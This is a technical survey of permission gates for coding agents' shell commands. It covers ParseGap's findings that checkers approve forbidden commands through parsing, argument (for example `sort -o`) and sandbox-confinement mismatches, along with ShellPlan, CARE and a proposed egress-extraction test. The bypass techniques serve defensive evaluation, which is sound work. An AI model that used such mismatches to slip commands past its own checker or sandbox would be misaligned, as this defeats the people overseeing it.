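1. It gives the command to an agent's own unmodified checker and records the decision.
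2. It runs the same command with Bash 5.2 in a fresh container that has no network.
3. It records which programs start and which files change.
4. It reports a violation if the checker allowed the command but the recorded effects break the policy.

The main policy lets an agent inspect files with listed programs such as `ls`, `grep` and `sort`, and forbids changing files or running any other program. A command counts as an attack only if it does something forbidden when Bash runs it, so malformed commands can't distort the results. Six test sets contain 4,174 such attacks. One set replays 33 attacks from published advisories, and the eight agents' checkers allowed between 6% and 64% of those.

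Li traced the violations to 17 root causes:

| Class | Root causes |
|---|---|
| The checker and Bash divide the text into different commands | 7 |
| A program's arguments, environment settings or redirections have effects the checker ignores | 5 |
| The sandbox or the built-in danger classifier fails to restrict an approved command | 2 |
| A user's allow rule overrides a question the checker should have asked | 1 |
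| The default for unattended use allows the command | 2 |

The preprint groups most of these failures into three kinds of mismatch.

One parsing mismatch is the tree-sitter-bash error that causes two of the agents to miss a second command. A rule that forbids the second command has no effect if the checker doesn't detect it.

**Argument** mismatches can occur even when the checker parses a command exactly as Bash does, so a better parser would not prevent them. For example, a checker that treats `sort` as a read-only program allows `sort -o sorted.txt names.txt`, even though the `-o` option makes `sort` write a file. Of Li's 55 test cases of this kind, the strictest checker allowed 9, one with handwritten rules for 15 programs allowed 20, and the other six allowed 39 to 47.

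**Confinement** mismatches occur when approving a command also weakens the sandbox. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command that matched an allow rule ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had chosen read-only mode. On its own, the sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 argument cases, but with the allow rules in place, 39 of them would have run outside it. If an egress check worked this way, a command that its text check wrongly approved would also bypass the proxy.

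Li also had two language models run selected attacks through the eight agents' ordinary command-line programs. Forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations of agent and model, including 14 in which the user had set rules against them. In most of these trials, Li asked the model for the command directly. The results show that the gates let such commands through, but they don't measure how often an injected instruction would lead a model to write one.

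### ShellPlan's results and assumptions

In the agents Li studied, a checker interprets each command and then the shell interprets it again. Li's alternative, ShellPlan, interprets the command once and itself starts the programs in the approved plan, so a parsing difference cannot add a program that the check missed. ShellPlan also has argument rules for 20 common programs, and approving a command in ShellPlan never changes the sandbox.

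ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attacks. In a further test, ten models each worked on 9 attack tasks and 10 harmless ones under different gates:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's rules | 56 | 84 | 2.1 ms |
| A language model | 6 | 87 | 6.1 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

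Most of the drop from 93 to 74 completed harmless tasks came from four of the ten tasks, which deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. On the six ordinary tasks, the models completed 49 of 60 with ShellPlan and 53 of 60 without a gate. The six most capable models completed all their ordinary tasks with or without the gate, while the four smaller ones often failed to find another way to write a refused command. The test had no human approver, so every command that ShellPlan would have referred to a person failed.

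In real use, the share of read-only commands that ShellPlan allows depends on how an agent usually writes them. Li replayed recorded sessions from two collections and found that ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only commands in the first and none of 108 in the second. Every command in the second collection began with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

Li proves that ShellPlan starts only the programs in an approved plan, apart from a few fixed checks of its own. A second proof limits which files those programs can write, but it rests on two assumptions:

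- The environment variables, the user's configuration and the programs installed outside the project are trustworthy.
- The 20 programs behave as ShellPlan's rules describe.

Li tested part of the second assumption by trying 1,213 options and found no errors in the rules about which options take a value. The first assumption is reasonable for checking file changes, but it seriously limits an egress check because settings outside the project often determine the destination.

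None of the 20 programs normally contacts a network in the forms ShellPlan allows, so the results show only that the design works for inspecting files. A version for `curl`, `ssh` or `git push` would need new rules and new tests. Li designed both ShellPlan and many of the attacks. Two rounds of review found 33 defects in earlier versions, 14 of them security problems, and a third still found a gap in the protection of Git's files.

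### CARE's scores and its language model

CARE gives each command a risk score and asks a language model only about borderline cases. According to Liu and colleagues, it works in three stages:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, removing wrappers and undoing simple disguises without running anything.
2. It gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for the type of program, the paths it uses, its match with 139 risky patterns, and its structure. The first three each have a weight of 0.3, and structure has a weight of 0.1.
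3. It allows a command with a total below 0.15 and refuses one with 0.35 or more. Between these limits, it refuses the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise asks the language model.

One of their examples is an ordinary copy to another machine:

```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

The command scores 0.40 for its program type and 0.75 for matching a pattern for copies between machines. The other two scores are zero, so the total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the limit for refusal. The language model classifies the command as safe, and the command runs.

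Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous commands and 329 harmless ones. It blocked 167 of the dangerous commands (75.9%) and 3 of the harmless ones (0.91%). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.64%.

The language model decided only 23 of the 549 cases. It changed the result in three of them, all harmless rsync copies that CARE would otherwise have blocked. The paper's statistical test confirms that three changes are too few to show a reliable improvement. In another test, CARE checked 600 commands that a model had written in response to requests for attacks. Without a guard, 74.8% ran successfully. CARE's fixed rules alone reduced this to 37.3%, but adding the language model raised it to 52.5%. The same model had written the attacks, which may explain why it accepted so many.

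Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would block 76 of them and about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of the commands it blocked would be harmless.

The rsync example also shows why a general safety score can't replace an egress policy. CARE receives no list of approved hosts, so if an agent mistakenly named a customer's server instead of gpu01, the command would look just as routine, and the language model's only clue would be an unfamiliar name.

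### No published accuracy figures for destinations

Li's ParseGap tests ran with the network off and recorded programs and files, so they can show that a checker wrongly allowed `curl`, but not that it misread curl's destination. For example, the only destination in `curl -so status.example.org docs.example.org` is docs.example.org, because `-o` makes status.example.org the output filename. A checker that reported status.example.org as the destination would score no worse in ParseGap.

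*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) also compares a gate's decisions with changes to files. In 65 test scripts, the gate prevented all 25 forbidden effects and blocked no harmless scripts. Jing lists effects outside the file system among the things it cannot detect.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) comes closer to measuring destinations. Its test setup has two recording services, one authorised and one not, and any contact with the unauthorised one counts as harm. This shows whether an agent reached an unauthorised host, but not whether a checker could have predicted the contact from the command.

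Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no accuracy figures for extracting destinations from agents' shell commands. Such figures may exist elsewhere, for example in a vendor's internal tests.

The closest published figures concern malware. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could find web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file paths in 634 malicious scripts without running them. The best model had an F1 score of 65.4%, compared with 22.4% for the best pattern-matching tool. The model found 91.7% of the items that appeared directly in a script but only 35.4% of those the script assembled through its own logic.

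These results don't carry over to coding agents. Malware authors hide addresses on purpose, while most agent commands contain them in plain text. Kim and colleagues also excluded values that depend on the machine running the script, which for an agent would rule out every host that comes from a configuration file. Their practice of reporting results by how hard each item is to recover would still suit an egress check.

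### A test of destination extraction

The missing test would run commands on an isolated network, record their connections and compare these with the extractor's list. It could work as follows:

1. **Collect commands.** Most should come from real agent sessions, with additional cases for rare features such as jump hosts. Variants of one command should stay together when the developer divides the collection into commands for improving the extractor and commands for testing it. Liu and colleagues divided their test commands in this way.
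2. **Build the network.** A DNS server gives each name its own address, so that every recorded connection identifies one name. All addresses lead to the tester's own web, SSH and Git servers. These have to give plausible answers, because a command that fails early may never reach its later destinations.
3. **Run the extractor.** It receives the same directory, configuration and environment variables as the shell, and the tester saves its list before the command starts.
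4. **Run the command.** Each command starts in a fresh container with fake credentials.
5. **Compare.** A reported destination is correct if its host, port and protocol match a recorded connection. Repeated connections from one command to the same destination count once.

The commands being tested must not have access to the connection record. In one of Jing's test runs, a script emptied the results file, erasing 47 earlier entries.

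Some commands need several runs to test an extractor. For `ssh web1 uptime || ssh web2 uptime`, the extractor should list both hosts, but the shell runs the second command only if the first fails. In a single run where web1 works, listing web2 would look like an error. The tester has to run the command once with web1 working and once with it failing, and combine the results.

Suppose that a test finds 1,200 true destinations. The extractor reports 1,180, of which 1,140 are correct:

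| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, the share of true destinations that it reported | 1,140 / 1,200 | 95% |
| Precision, the share of reported destinations that are true | 1,140 / 1,180 | 96.6% |
| Missed, but the extractor marked the command undecided | 48 / 1,200 | 4% |
| Missed without any warning | 12 / 1,200 | 1% |

The 12 destinations in the last row matter most because the gate doesn't detect that its list is missing them. If the policy permits the other hosts in the command, the gate allows the command, and an auditor reading the log would have no reason to review it. The proxy may still block the connection, unless it starts on another machine. For the 48 destinations in the rows above, the gate detects that its list may be incomplete, so it refers the command to a person or turns off network access.

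Choosing an extractor by recall alone can therefore lead to the wrong choice. An extractor that found 1,164 of the 1,200 destinations would have a recall of 97%, but if it gave no warning about the other 36, it would have three times as many silent misses as the first extractor.

The test should also report how many commands the extractor marked undecided, and how many of those contacted no host beyond the ones it had listed. Otherwise, an extractor could avoid silent misses by marking every command undecided, which would make it useless.

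Tests should score the extracted destinations separately from the gate's decision, because a cautious gate can hide extraction errors. Jing's gate referred an action to a person whenever it found no file path, even if the action had a path that the gate had failed to extract. Jing discovered this only after relaxing the rule, when the gate approved one such action. An egress gate that asks a person about every command with no extracted destinations could hide missed hosts in the same way.

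The tester can also check the tests by breaking the extractor on purpose. If removing the rule for `-J` changes no results, the collection contains no useful jump-host case. Jing made 50 such changes to the gate, and the tests detected 46. Three of the other four revealed cases missing from the tests.

If a test of 1,200 independent destinations has no silent misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.25% at the usual 95% confidence level. Commands from the same project tend to resemble each other, so their destinations are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

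### Separate records for later SSH hops

In the running example, a record made on the agent's machine would not contain the bastion's connection to gpu01. A test scored against that record would count an error if the extractor reported gpu01 and no error if the extractor missed it.

Suppose that 150 of the 1,200 destinations are behind another machine, such as a jump host, and that the extractor correctly reports 140 of them. A test that recorded only the agent's own connections would include only 1,050 true destinations. It would count 1,000 of the 1,180 reported destinations as correct instead of 1,140, so measured precision would fall from 96.6% to 84.7%. An extractor that ignored destinations behind other machines would report 1,040 destinations, of which the same 1,000 would count as correct. Its measured precision would be 96.2%, higher than that of the extractor that finds those destinations.

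The tester therefore also has to run the intermediate SSH servers and record the connections each one opens. Each record must include the machine that opened the connection, and the tester has to match the record to the command that caused the connection. Running one command at a time makes this easy. Each server should also resolve hostnames itself, as it would in real use.

When a test command forwards a port, the tester also has to send a request through that port. With `ssh -N -L 8080:wiki.example.com:80 bastion.example.com`, the bastion doesn't contact wiki.example.com until a program connects to port 8080 on the agent's machine. Without that request, the extractor's correct entry for wiki.example.com will look like an error.

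Tests should also cover reused SSH connections. The tester can run each command first with no connection open and then with one already open to the same host. In the second run, the server's session record may be the only evidence that the command used that host.

### A log-only period before blocking

A test collection won't contain every command that a company's agents run, so the gate can run in log-only mode before it starts blocking. In this mode, it records the decision it would have made and lets every command run. Metere's launch gate has such a mode, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an egress proxy with a similar one.

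Log-only mode gives no protection, so any existing limits should stay in force. A proxy can keep blocking forbidden hosts while the new text check only records its decisions. The developer can still compare the two sets of results, because the proxy also logs the connections it refuses.

| What the logs contain | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A connection missing from a list that the extractor marked complete | A silent miss | Correct the extractor and add the command to the tests |
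| A listed host that the command never contacted | A wrong rule, or a branch that did not run | Check the command by hand |
| A legitimate command that the gate would have refused | A missing policy entry, or a wrongly extracted host | Correct whichever is wrong |
| Many undecided commands that use the same program | A missing rule for that program | Add the rule |

The proxy's log doesn't cover later SSH hops, so the developer also needs the logs from the company's bastions. The logs should span a period long enough to include infrequent work, such as a monthly release.

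Recorded traffic can also help test policy changes. Agent Assembly's *Enforce an egress policy* describes a simulator command that replays logged requests against a new allowlist without blocking anything. In its example, the simulator rejects raw.githubusercontent.com even though the allowlist contains `*.githubusercontent.com`, because it compares only exact names. The live proxy supports wildcards and would allow the host. Running the gate in log-only mode first avoids this mismatch if it uses the same matching code that will later block commands.

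The developer can then turn on blocking in stages, starting with programs whose logs show few errors. `curl` and `wget` will probably be ready before SSH. When a proxy changes from logging to blocking, it also has to handle connections that are already open. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* closes every connection opened under the old policy before it confirms that the new one is in effect.

Log-only mode can't show how agents react to a refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports tests of coding agents under a strict security policy. The agents had at least one connection refused in 500 of 2,051 trials. Those trials averaged 10.5 refusals each, mostly because the agents kept trying. Refusals may therefore rise sharply once blocking begins, even if the gate makes no more errors than before. Counting each combination of task and destination once gives a fairer comparison with the log-only period.
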